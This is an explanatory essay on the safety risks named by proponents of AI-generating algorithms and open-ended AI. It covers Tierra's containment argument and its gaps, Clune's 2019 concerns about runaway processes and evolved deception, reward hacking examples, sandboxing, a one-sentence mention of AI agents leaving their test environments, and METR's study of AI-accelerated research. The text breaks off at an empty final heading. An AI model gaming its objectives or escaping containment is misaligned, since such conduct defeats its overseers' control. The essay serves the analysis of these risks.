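# The risks that advocates of AI-generating algorithms and open-ended AI name in their own work

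## What are AI-generating algorithms and open-ended AI, and who argues for them?

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is an algorithm that would by itself produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. The algorithm would have to learn everything such a system needs: the layout of its neural network (a program of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change in training), its learning rules, and its training environments. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed the idea under that name in 2019.

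Open-ended AI is an older and looser research program than AI-generating algorithms. It aims to build software that keeps producing new and interesting things with no final target. The two programs share most of their advocates, several of whom have also written about the dangers of what they hope to build.

### The manual path and the alternative

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasted his proposal with what he called the manual path, which he thought nearly the whole field was following without saying so. On this path, researchers discover the parts of intelligence one at a time. He listed several dozen candidates, including attention, memory, curiosity and planning. Someone must then combine the parts into a working mind, which is the step he doubted. A part that works well with some components may fail with others, and a machine with hundreds of them would be very hard to debug. Academic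 science also rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, while combining the parts might need something like the Apollo program.

His alternative is to let a search process find the parts and the combination together. He gave two main reasons to expect this to work. The first is that learned solutions have tended to displace hand-made ones in machine learning. Computer vision, for example, relied for years on feature detectors that people designed, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own features overtook them. The second is that the approach has already worked once, when Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human mind.

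The second reason is weaker than it seems. Evolution took place across a whole planet over more than a billion years, and Clune conceded that nobody knows whether researchers can extract its key ingredients and run them with a practical amount of computing power. He thought an AI-GA somewhat more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, with "high uncertainty", and argued that even a 1 to 5 percent chance would justify more investment. He also stressed that an AI-GA need not use evolution, since other optimization methods could drive the search.

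### The three pillars

Clune divided the work into three "pillars". The first is to learn architectures, the wiring of neural networks. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021), an MIT Technology Review article, gives an example from 2018, when Esteban Real and his colleagues at Google used an automated search to design an image-recognition network that beat the best human designs of the time.

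The second pillar is to learn the learning algorithms themselves. MAML, a method from Chelsea Finn and her colleagues, searches for starting settings that let a network learn any task in a given family with very little further training. According to Heaven, Finn hopes for a robot that learns to walk on flat ground and then adapts quickly to slopes or grass.

The third pillar is to generate the training environments, and Clune considered it the hardest and least studied. His main example was POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had introduced earlier that year. POET invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while it trains walkers to cross them. It starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats three operations:

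- It makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries walkers out on one another's courses, and swaps in a newcomer that does better than the resident.

Two filters control the difficulty of the courses. A course can produce offspring only once its walker scores at least 200 points (a course counts as solved at 230). A new course enters the pool only if its walker initially scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. The most novel of these get priority.

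The swapping mattered a great deal. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into a kneeling shuffle, which was good enough there. A copy of it on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up and jump. POET later moved that upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling gait given the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched off the swapping, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses.

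Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had produced. These walkers learned to stop in front of the first wide gap, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. Their best score on the gap course was 17.9. This comparison favors POET because it uses only courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some tests have to be chosen afterward when an algorithm has no preset target. A second, fairer control led walkers toward the same courses through a conventional series of gradually harder ones, using the same amount of computation. This often worked for the easiest class of target course but failed for the two harder classes.

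POET worked in a two-dimensional simulated world. Clune pointed out that it could vary the gaps and stumps in the terrain but could never have produced a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess.

### Search without a fixed target

In most machine learning, the designer sets a fixed objective, and training adjusts the system until its score stops improving. Open-ended search has no such stopping point and keeps producing new and different results, each a possible stepping stone to others. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) presented open-ended search to a general technical audience as a grand challenge on a par with AI.

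Evolution is the model for this research because it produced human intelligence while selecting only for survival and reproduction, not for intelligence as such. Each solution created new problems for other organisms to solve. Trees created niches for vines and canopy butterflies, gazelles for cheetahs, and cheetahs for the microorganisms inside them.

Clune argued, borrowing from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, that aiming directly at a goal can fail. If a breeder who wanted human-level intelligence began with bacteria and kept whichever did best on IQ tests, every bacterium would score zero, so the test would give no guidance. An objective can also mislead, as it did with the walkers that learned to stand still. Clune made the same point with microwave ovens, whose technology came from radar. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have led to the microwave.

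Stanley and Lehman's answer was an algorithm called novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards only behavior unlike anything seen before. On some mazes and walking problems, it succeeded where goal-driven search got stuck. Novelty alone is not enough, though, because random noise is always new. Lisa Soros has said that a good open-ended system should surprise its observers, but in a way that makes sense afterward. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues later turned her idea into a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024).

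Clune distinguished open-endedness from AI-GAs. An AI-GA could have the single task of passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's) and would halt once it succeeded. An open-ended system could compose new kinds of music forever without coming near general intelligence. The distinction matters for safety because some AI-GAs may avoid the hazards of having no final target, and some open-ended systems may avoid those of creating general intelligence.

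So far, open-endedness has been more a goal than an achievement. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) wrote that every open-ended system to date, including an enhanced version of POET, had slowed and eventually stopped producing anything interesting. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued that then-current foundation models were not open-ended either. They gave the example of AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a vast simulated 3D world, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

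### What foundation models changed

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large model that developers train on broad data and then use in many systems. From about 2022, these models gave open-ended search two things it had lacked.

Language models offered a sensible way to vary programs. Evolving computer code by random changes works poorly because almost any random change breaks the program. Lehman and colleagues replaced the random changes with edits from a language model trained on the changes human programmers make to their own code. In one test they planted five bugs in a short program. Random mutation never fixed all five in a single step in 100,000 trials, while the language model could. Four of the five bugs were misnamed variables, which such a model would be expected to catch, so the test probably exaggerates its general advantage. Their main experiment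 is stronger evidence. The combined system started from one mediocre hand-written design for a simulated walking robot and generated hundreds of thousands of working designs, in a domain that was not part of the model's training. *From Text to Life* (2024), a survey of language models in artificial life, describes similar uses in evolving neural network architectures and the prompts that steer language models.

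The other was a stand-in for human taste. An agent that picks its own tasks can spend forever on trivial ones, such as laying out silverware in slightly new arrangements, and researchers had never found a formula for "interesting" that an algorithm would not exploit. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, gave a language model a description of what an agent could already do and used it to pick out the tasks that people would find worth learning next. They cut the chance of training on the rest by a factor of 1,000. They tested this in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were far too hard. Their method beat both random choice and a method that considered only where the agent was improving. The boring tasks were numerical repeats, such as collecting two pieces of wood and then three, so spotting them took less taste than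 the word "interesting" suggests.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model proposes new tasks, and a second step compares each proposal with earlier tasks and discards the uninteresting ones. Hughes and colleagues concluded more generally that foundation models can now perform both parts of an evolutionary process, variation and selection.

This changed the research program as well as speeding it up. In 2019, Clune mostly envisioned intelligence developing on its own from simple beginnings in simulated worlds, although he did suggest giving the environment generator access to the internet, partly so that the resulting AI would understand people better. The newer systems start from an enormous amount of human writing, so they fall somewhere between his two paths. They can also write ordinary code in languages such as Python, so they are no longer limited to producing stick figures on an obstacle course.

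### The people

The advocates form a small circle.

- Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system of the early 1990s in which self-copying programs evolved in a shared memory and produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites.
- Kenneth Stanley was a professor at the University of Central Florida and later, according to SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I*, a podcast page, led a team at OpenAI on open-endedness.
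- Joel Lehman, who devised novelty search with Stanley, worked at Uber and OpenAI and is a co-author of POET, *Evolution through Large Models* and *OMNI*.
- Lisa Soros worked with Stanley on the conditions that an evolving system must meet to be open-ended.
- Jeff Clune later moved to OpenAI and the University of British Columbia, and GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an investor's announcement, names him among the co-founders of Recursive, a company that wants to build self-improving AI.
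- Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher at Uber, was first author of the group's main paper on safety.
- Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind was joint first author of the 2024 paper on superhuman intelligence.
- Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of that paper and another co-founder of Recursive, is a professor at University College London and a former principal scientist at Google DeepMind, as The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million* reports.

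Most of these advocates have written papers together, and Clune thanks Stanley and Lehman first in his 2019 essay. Their agreement about risks and benefits is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

### Some safety terms

AI safety studies why AI systems behave in ways their designers didn't intend, and how to prevent this. Three of its terms come up often in this debate.

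Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure in a way the designer did not want. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call this reward hacking in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its own bag so it can collect the same dirt forever.

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. Hunger helped human ancestors survive when food was scarce, but Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries today, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. Unlike the vacuum cleaner's measure, which was bad to begin with, hunger was a good guide until the surroundings changed.

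A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can reach. A program in a sandbox might have one folder to write to and no internet connection. Heaven instead uses the word for the lifelike simulated playground where Clune imagines agents learning.

Advocates and those who report on them raise safety in very different places, from half a sentence to an entire paper:

| Year | Authors | Kind of document | Where a safety passage stands |
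|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Clune | Essay proposing a research program | Section 4, just before the conclusions |
| 2020 | Ecoffet and colleagues | Research agenda addressed to the artificial life community | The whole paper |
| 2021 | Heaven | Magazine article based on interviews | The closing part |
| 2023 | Zhang and colleagues | Technical paper with experiments | The first sentence of the introduction, as a condition on the promised gains |
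| 2024 | Hughes and colleagues | Position paper at a machine learning conference | Section 4 |

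## Why did the first digital-evolution researchers think their programs could not escape?

In 1989 Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, set out to make computer programs evolve. Computer viruses could already copy themselves, but they did not evolve, and Ray wanted programs that did both. So he had to explain, decades before Clune's essay on AI-GAs, why such programs would not spread to other people's computers, and his explanation was mostly right for the system he built.

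### How Tierra worked

Ray's system, Tierra, ran in a block of computer memory that he called the soup. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a soup with room for about 60,000 instructions, each an elementary step such as adding one to a number or jumping to another part of the program. Ray started with a single program, or "organism", of 80 instructions that only copied itself. It found its own beginning and end, worked out its length, reserved that much memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then ran as a separate organism.

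Tierra gave each organism a small slice of processor time in turn. Once the soup was 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper started deleting organisms, mainly old ones and those whose instructions kept failing. Tierra also introduced random errors by flipping one bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it executed, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that organisms copied. Ray set no other target, and the organisms that copied themselves most successfully became common.

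Thomas Ray expected to spend years getting programs to evolve in Tierra, but they began evolving on the first run, in January 1990. He told Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, "I never had to write another creature."

Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. A single flipped bit could produce the first one by turning the label on an organism's copying routine into the label that marked the organism's end. The organism then measured itself only up to that label and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but it could run a neighbor's copying routine, because Tierra let organisms read and run one another's code but not overwrite it.

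Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites got around it. "Hyper-parasites" evolved later, capturing the parasites' processor time and using it to copy themselves. Their descendants could reproduce only in groups, and 27-instruction cheaters later slipped in between the members. At the end of one very long run, Ray found an organism that had sped up its copying with a trick that human programmers also use.

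Ray had designed none of this. Evolution had exploited a permission he had left open. That was thrilling for a biologist, but it also gave people reason to wonder what else evolution might exploit.

### From a locked computer to an imaginary one

Ray first planned to write his organisms in the code of a real computer. According to Levy, he intended to use an isolated PC labeled "containment facility," with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Someone could still have moved the organisms to another machine through carelessness or sabotage. About a year earlier, a Cornell student had released the Internet Worm, a program that copied itself across the network. Ray's organisms would also have kept changing, and selection would have favored the ones that were hardest to remove, much as DDT favors resistant insects.

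Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, who studied artificial life at Los Alamos, suggested a way around this. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, including one that nobody has built. Ray could therefore invent a computer, simulate it in software, and write his organisms in its language.

Ray gave three reasons for not evolving programs in real machine code. The most urgent was the risk of producing viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate. He also wanted to be able to move his system to new hardware. Finally, he doubted that real machine code could evolve much, because it is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks the program. He acknowledged that this brittleness might make his other reasons moot, since code that can't evolve won't turn into a virus.

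The invented language also solved the brittleness problem. It had only 32 instructions, and organisms found code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses, so they tolerated mutations much better. The main drawback was that a simulated computer runs slower than a real one. But the safest design was also the one most likely to make the experiment work, which probably helps explain why Ray accepted the safeguard so readily.

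### The containment argument

By April 1992 the argument was in circulation. In a draft from that time, Ray (1992) wrote that the organisms "can not escape because they run exclusively on a virtual computer". He gave a fuller version in *Containment*, part of a 1995 proposal. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A Tierra organism is a string of instructions for a computer that exists only as a simulation.
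2. No real processor uses those instructions. Outside the simulator, the organism is inert data.
3. Mutation and selection change the string. They do not change the simulator or the meaning of the instructions.
4. So anything that evolves in Tierra is still a string in the same language, and is still inert outside.

Ray compared an organism on a real computer to the numbers in a spreadsheet, which are not going to start copying themselves.

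This argument is good because it doesn't depend on the organisms being stupid or on anyone watching them. If the premises hold, even an extraordinarily sophisticated organism couldn't run on an ordinary computer, because its sophistication wouldn't change the language it is written in.

In *The Virtual Machine*, Ray (1996) claimed that the invented language provided "absolute security", but he did not claim this for evolving programs in general. He conceded that if someone modified a conventional computer so that programs could evolve on it, those programs might spread to other computers of the same kind. He thought they would probably stop evolving there, and perhaps stop reproducing, unless the new hosts had the same modifications.

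### Network Tierra

Tierra's organisms stayed small, and Ray thought their world was too simple. In a single soup, nothing could beat a short program that copied itself quickly. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) therefore suggested spreading the soup over the internet. Volunteers would run Tierra in the background on thousands of computers, donating their spare processor time. Organisms would do better if they could find idle machines, perhaps by migrating around the planet to stay on its night side. Ray hoped this would set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to about 600 million years ago.

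The plan put the organisms on a network much like the one the Internet Worm had attacked. Ray extended his argument to cover this, saying that the organisms would move through a simulated network, just as they already ran on a simulated computer. Charrel, an engineer who helped build the network version, explains in the technical report *Tierra Network Version* (1995) that the organisms could perceive only this simplified network. When an organism "sent" something, the Tierra software interpreted the request and passed the data to another copy of Tierra. The channels connected only copies of Tierra, and the software that ran them did not evolve.

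In *Containment*, Ray compared this to email. He wrote that humans are out of control and sometimes malicious, but that their messages do no harm on the network because they are only data. The comparison is weaker than he thought, because data can do harm when the program that handles it has a bug. The Internet Worm, for example, had spread partly through a flaw in sendmail, a common mail program.

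Ray also promised to put hard limits on how much each organism could send, monitor the traffic, and, if necessary, take processor time away from organisms that used the network. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

### What the workshops concluded

Ray and his collaborators discussed security at a 1995 workshop. According to the workshop's report, the most common fear about the project was that the organisms would get loose on the internet. The report compared this idea to *Terminator 2* and *Jurassic Park*, and recorded unanimous agreement that it was not a security issue.

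The participants' unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ray's *Who* lists eleven participants, most of them there to work on Tierra or a related system. Ray drafted the report and revised it after eight of the others commented. Those eight did not include Shimomura or Julia Menapace, the only two participants with security listed as a specialty. No one had finished testing the system, either. *A network experiment* (Ray, 1995) describes how institutions in Europe, the United States and Japan offered about 130 computers for a trial network, mainly so that Shimomura could experiment on it, but he did not want to do that during the workshop.

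He opened the discussion by distinguishing what people want a system to do, what they think it does, and what it really does. The participants based their conclusion that the programs could not escape on what they thought Tierra did.

The researchers took other threats more seriously than escape. Shimomura pointed out that a large Tierra network would be a huge general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world, and that outsiders might want to use it. Someone could design an organism that competed well in the soup while doing a calculation for its author, such as breaking a code. The volunteers would then be donating processor time to a stranger's project, possibly an objectionable one.

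Ray, an ecologist, replied that bananas planted in a wild rain forest die. Similarly, an organism with extra work to do would lose to organisms that only copied themselves, or evolution would remove the extra work. Some participants thought a talented programmer could overcome this problem. Everyone, including Ray, agreed that an attacker who kept adding large numbers of organisms could at least maintain a population of them. They suggested building tools to detect such an attack.

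They also worried about privacy. Tierra ran on spare processor time, so its speed on a given machine was a clue to whether the owner was using it, and the network shared that information. The participants decided to describe both risks in Tierra's documentation so that volunteers could judge for themselves.

Ray (1996), in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*, reported that a colleague had tried the takeover, using organisms designed to displace the wild ones and make room for useful code. Evolution removed the behavior his plan depended on before the takeover was complete. This supports Ray's banana argument to some extent, but it was one person's unfinished attempt, and he had chosen not to use the flooding approach that everyone expected to work.

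### Which premises does the argument need?

The argument holds only if the simulator works correctly. If an organism triggered a bug that made the simulator write to the wrong part of the real computer's memory, the organism might no longer be just data. Such bugs occurred in May 1996, when Ray's team ran the network version with mutation switched on. It quickly crashed with segmentation violations, which occur when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use. The mutated organisms had used instructions that nobody had properly tested. The team fixed the faults over the next two weeks. Ray's text claiming "absolute security" is dated less than two months after the crash.

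Crashing the software would not have been enough for an organism to escape. It would also have had to use the fault to insert working code for a real processor, in a language it had never used. Getting halfway would have brought no benefit, so natural selection would not have favored steps toward escape, and it would have taken an extraordinary accident. The risk was tiny, but it depended on the quality of the software, so the containment was not "absolute".

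Containment also requires narrow input and output. Tierra's organisms could reach the outside world only by making the simulator send messages to other copies of Tierra. They could request information about how busy distant machines were, but were supposed to do so only when their existing information was out of date. Mutations damaged this check, and the volume of requests grew by a factor of between a hundred and a thousand early in evolution. Ray had anticipated excessive traffic in his proposal, and he responded by making each request use ten times as much processor time. No organism had escaped, but the evolved organisms had put a load on a real network through the channel they were allowed to use.

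The argument also assumes that no human carries the evolved programs out, and Ray's own plans are the biggest problem for that assumption. In the "Harvest Time" section of his 1995 proposal, people would explore the reserve, capture promising organisms, breed them for useful work and sell them as software. The obvious products would be programs that moved around the internet on a user's behalf. To make them faster, developers might translate them into code that ran directly on customers' machines.

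That translation would remove the language barrier that the whole argument depends on. Ray also proposed that developers "neuter" the finished products so that they could not reproduce, and run them where no mutations occurred. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on someone checking that the neutering worked. Ray thought that users could verify such a program's performance without verifying its code, as the owner of a guard dog can see that it barks at strangers without understanding its brain. Checking performance may be enough to judge whether a program is useful, but it is a poor way to find out whether the program has kept some ability to copy itself that it hasn't yet used.

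### Why the argument never faced a hard test

Little came of this because the organisms never became complex. Ray wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that the original Tierra always ended in permanent stasis after a period of rich evolution. The network version's most encouraging result was an organism whose parts specialized into three types instead of two. Evolved digital organisms had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that in a separate study, Tierran organisms grew longer during a run without becoming more complex.

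The programs were so simple that a much weaker container would probably have held them, so the lack of a reported escape is weak evidence that the containment was good.

In the 1994 magazine article *Virtual Evolution*, Slack wrote that a "unique language" would keep the creatures from escaping and devouring their host computers. Avida, a later and widely used system, also ran its organisms on simulated processors. Charles Ofria and Titus Brown, who worked on Avida, attended the 1995 workshop and commented on the report that dismissed escape. Discover (2005) described billions of Avida's organisms on 200 computers at Michigan State University and likened them to computer viruses that could mutate. The comparison fits how they reproduced but not the danger, since a virus, unlike Avida's organisms, uses the language of the machine it infects.

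### What changes when the evolving thing is ordinary code

Ray's argument does not apply to newer systems like those described in the previous section, which often evolve programs in Python or another common language, with a language model writing the changes.

| What the argument needs | In Tierra | With ordinary code from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A language that is inert outside | 32 invented instructions | A language that runs on almost any computer |
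| A simulator that evolution cannot alter | Fixed software, with some bugs | In self-modifying systems, the program may be able to edit parts of its own surroundings |
| Narrow input and output | Messages between copies of Tierra | Often files, system commands or internet access |
| No human carrying results out | True at first, but Ray planned to harvest organisms | Useful code is often the whole purpose |

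The old argument does not apply to such code even when it runs in a virtual machine, because virtual machines today usually imitate ordinary computers so that ordinary software will run on them. Ray mentioned a program that imitated an IBM PC on a Macintosh. Software from that simulated PC would also run on a real one. Tierra was protected because its simulated computer had no real counterpart, but modern code is useful mostly because it can run on real computers.

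Brittleness no longer offers much protection either, because the language-model edits that Lehman and colleagues introduced are much less likely than random mutations to break a program.

A process that uses a language model can also draw on knowledge that Tierra lacked. Tierra's mutations were random. In the network version, organisms could read a few facts about the real machines, such as their speed and type of operating system, but nothing about how to write programs for them. A language model has learned from human writing about operating systems, networks and security flaws, so it might produce a program that uses such a flaw without first trying millions of useless variations. This doesn't mean it will try to, but Tierra was protected from its own bugs because random mutations were unlikely to exploit them, and that protection is much weaker here.

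The remaining safeguard is the sandbox. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, relied on one to restrict code that would also work outside it. The AI Scientist, a system that automates research, at first had very little sandboxing, and in 2026 some AI agents left their test environments. A sandbox has to block every route that matters, including routes its designers haven't thought of. Ray's first plan, with its isolated PC and metal bars, had the same weakness, and he replaced it with a language that would be useless to any program that got out.

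## Which dangers did Clune name when he proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019?

Thomas Ray kept Tierra safe by making sure that nothing it produced would work outside the simulation. In his 2019 essay, Jeff Clune hoped that a general AI developed entirely in simulated worlds could control a robot and quickly learn to get around in the real world. Ray's kind of containment would have prevented that, and Clune devoted Section 4 to what might go wrong.

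In his 2019 paper, Clune wrote mostly about the dangers that AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) would add to those of general AI. He did not discuss whether anyone should build general AI at all, a question he thought deserved its own treatment.

### A process that could start without warning

Clune's largest concern was that an AI-GA is "by definition" an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than its makers. Many AI researchers expected progress to be slow and predictable. He thought AI-GAs might be an exception, for roughly these reasons:

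1. An AI-GA needs several ingredients at once, and the others may accomplish little while one is missing.
2. Nobody has the full list, so nobody can tell how close a given experiment is.
3. By the time someone adds the last ingredient, there may already be enough computing power to run the whole thing.
4. That experiment could then go much further than earlier ones on the same hardware, and the researcher might find out only afterward.

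He compared this to the science-fiction scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep, and wakes to find it has created sentient life. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon, and he expected to see signs of progress first. But he also thought the jump could come when nobody believed an AI-GA was close.

POET offers some support for the idea that one missing ingredient can matter a great deal. It could not solve its hardest obstacle courses without swapping walkers between them. But the swapping did not start a runaway process, and POET eventually stopped producing anything interesting.

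The sleeping scientist is more plausible if enough computing power already exists and only an idea is missing. Clune wrote that he would be far more confident in AI-GAs if vastly more computing power appeared overnight, which suggests that he saw computing power as a major obstacle. If it is scarcer than ideas, the decisive run would probably be one of the largest anyone had attempted, with a big budget and many people watching it.

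The phrase "by definition" is also too strong. Clune's own example of an AI-GA that halts once it passes the Turing test would not run away, although the AI it produced might still be dangerous.

Clune also recommended open-ended search partly because it requires no definition or measure of general intelligence, since "we will know it when we see it." This makes the problem worse, because without such a measure an automatic alarm would have nothing to check while the researcher was asleep. Clune didn't present this as a risk.

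### Competitive worlds and the values they produce

Clune thought an AI-GA was less likely than the manual path to produce an AI with values like ours. People who build a system piece by piece have some control over each piece. An AI-GA leaves more to the search, which keeps whatever traits help an agent succeed in its simulated world. If that world is brutally competitive, those traits may include violence, hatred, jealousy and deception.

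The most dangerous setup, competition "red in tooth and claw," may also be the most promising, because it was part of the only process known to have produced general intelligence. A researcher in a hurry might therefore copy it. Clune pointed out that an organization that believed competition was faster would have a reason to try it, even if the belief was wrong. One careful researcher can't solve the problem, because somebody else can still run the competitive version.

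Harmful results can also be unintended. Clune noted that AI routinely surprises researchers with strategies they didn't want, and he expected this to happen more often as systems became more powerful. The walkers that learned to stand still in front of a gap are a mild example.

Tierra supports part of this argument. Its parasites and cheaters show that competition can reward exploitation even when nobody intends it. But these tiny programs have no values, and they don't show whether an intelligent agent would keep its bad habits in a new setting. Clune expected general AI to learn quickly in unfamiliar surroundings, and it might learn that deception no longer helped it. But learning new facts doesn't necessarily change what an agent wants, just as it doesn't stop people from getting hungry.

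In 2017, Stanley and colleagues had drawn a hopeful conclusion from the same premise, that the world an agent evolves in shapes its values. Their essay introducing open-endedness had only a few sentences on risk. They wrote that open-ended search might lead to an AI that matched or even surpassed its creators, and that this connected their field to AI safety. They then discussed value alignment, which they described as making sure that a powerful AI's objective mathematically includes human values.

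They suggested that working out which environments would encourage such values to evolve might be easier than defining the values mathematically. One could create, for instance, "an artificial world in which gentle cooperation naturally flourishes." They argued that open-endedness had already produced human values.

It also produced human cruelty, which Stanley and colleagues did not mention. An agent that cooperates because it benefits may stop when it no longer does, and a designer who watches it only in the gentle world will not see that its cooperation is conditional. Stanley and colleagues did not explain how to build such a world or how to check what its inhabitants valued. Clune was more realistic because he also considered which worlds researchers would be tempted to build.

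### A mind that nobody understands in time

Clune's argument about understanding begins with a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." People who assemble an AI from parts will know something about what each part does and why. An AI-GA is more likely to produce a very large black box. People might eventually work out how it thinks, but that could take many years. Safety depends most on how well they understand the AI around the time it becomes very powerful.

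Clune then conceded that a large system built by hand might be so opaque that the extra opacity of an AI-GA would make no practical difference. Neural networks in 2019 were tiny compared with what general AI would probably need, and researchers already found them very hard to understand. The concession is fair, but it narrows the gap between the two paths by making the manual path look worse, without making AI-GAs look any easier to understand.

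Earlier in the essay, Clune had treated the same opacity as a reason for more research. He wrote that if an AI-GA succeeded first, people would still want to build general AI by hand to understand how it worked. That makes sense as science but not as a safety plan, because people would understand the AI only after it existed.

Clune also worried about the simulated agents. Evolution caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and an AI-GA might cause similar suffering in agents that can feel. He thought a perfect simulation of a human brain and body would probably have the same sensations as a person. He asked whether society should ban research into algorithms that cause such suffering, but left the question open.

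### "More dangerous," and what to do about it

Clune concluded that AI-GA research is more dangerous than the manual path. He acknowledged that readers might wonder why he was promoting it, and answered in part that society was better off knowing about the AI-GA path and its risks. He also said that raising some of these possibilities was risky for his career.

Clune did not say how much more dangerous his approach was. He argued that even unlikely disasters deserve discussion, as people would discuss an asteroid with a 1 percent chance of ending civilization. He used that figure only for the asteroid and gave no probability for any of the hazards he named.

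Clune discussed precautions in one short paragraph. He called for investment in safety research specific to AI-GAs. He wanted the people building AI-GAs to stay in constant communication with safety researchers, and ideally to do safety research themselves. He also wrote that each scientist "must take precautions" to try to keep the research safe and to ensure that any resulting AI had values aligned with ours.

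Clune left most of the practical questions open. He did not say what the safety research should study, who should pay for it, how much of it people should finish before running a promising AI-GA, or what should happen if the safety researchers objected to an experiment. His instruction to take precautions is the vaguest part, since he proposed no way to contain the system, no cap on computing power, no monitoring, and no result that should make a researcher stop.

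Clune could easily have suggested some of these. A run could stop automatically after a fixed time until someone inspects it, which would at least help when a scientist leaves it running overnight. Ray had already planned hard limits and monitoring for the network version of Tierra. Clune's precautions also do little about an organization that knowingly chooses the brutal method because it seems faster, although he had identified that problem himself.

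Clune's essay was mainly a proposal for a research program, so it would be unfair to expect a full safety plan from it. The next year, he followed some of his own advice by writing a research agenda on the safety of open-ended AI with Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman.

### Was he right about text generators?

Clune thought that some other AI projects, unlike AI-GAs, could not produce this kind of surprise. He wrote that a computer trained to recognize images, play Go or generate text would not "suddenly become sentient," however much computing power someone used to train it.

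Taken literally, this is a claim about sentience, the capacity to feel. Events have neither confirmed nor refuted it, because there is no accepted test for sentience in a machine. But Clune was discussing the unexpected arrival of general AI, so he probably also meant that such training wouldn't lead to it unexpectedly, and that broader claim has held up less well.

He explains his reasoning most clearly in an earlier passage about agents that learn by playing against themselves. He argued that no amount of practice at Go will produce an agent that can write poetry or do science, because the game involves neither. This argument is convincing for Go but much less so for text. Generating text turned out to be a much broader task than it looked, because people write about poetry, science, programming and nearly everything else, and a system that gets very good at predicting text has to learn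 something about all of them.

In Clune's defense, developers have not only made text generators bigger but also trained today's leading models in other ways, such as by rewarding them for completing tasks. The models improved gradually, over years and many releases, and no text generator suddenly became generally intelligent. But language models now help build their successors, while Clune had expected AI that creates AI to come from a different kind of research.

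### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR's staff access to internal data for eleven weeks. They looked at training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and did about fifteen interviews.

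METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

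That interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

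METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers mostly used the Claude models as assistants, and The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes METR as seeing only "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. What METR studied is closer to the mixture of approaches that Clune expected to see in practice, with people still in charge of the search, and is not yet an AI-GA.

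In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much more dramatic effect, estimating that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

### The missing evidence

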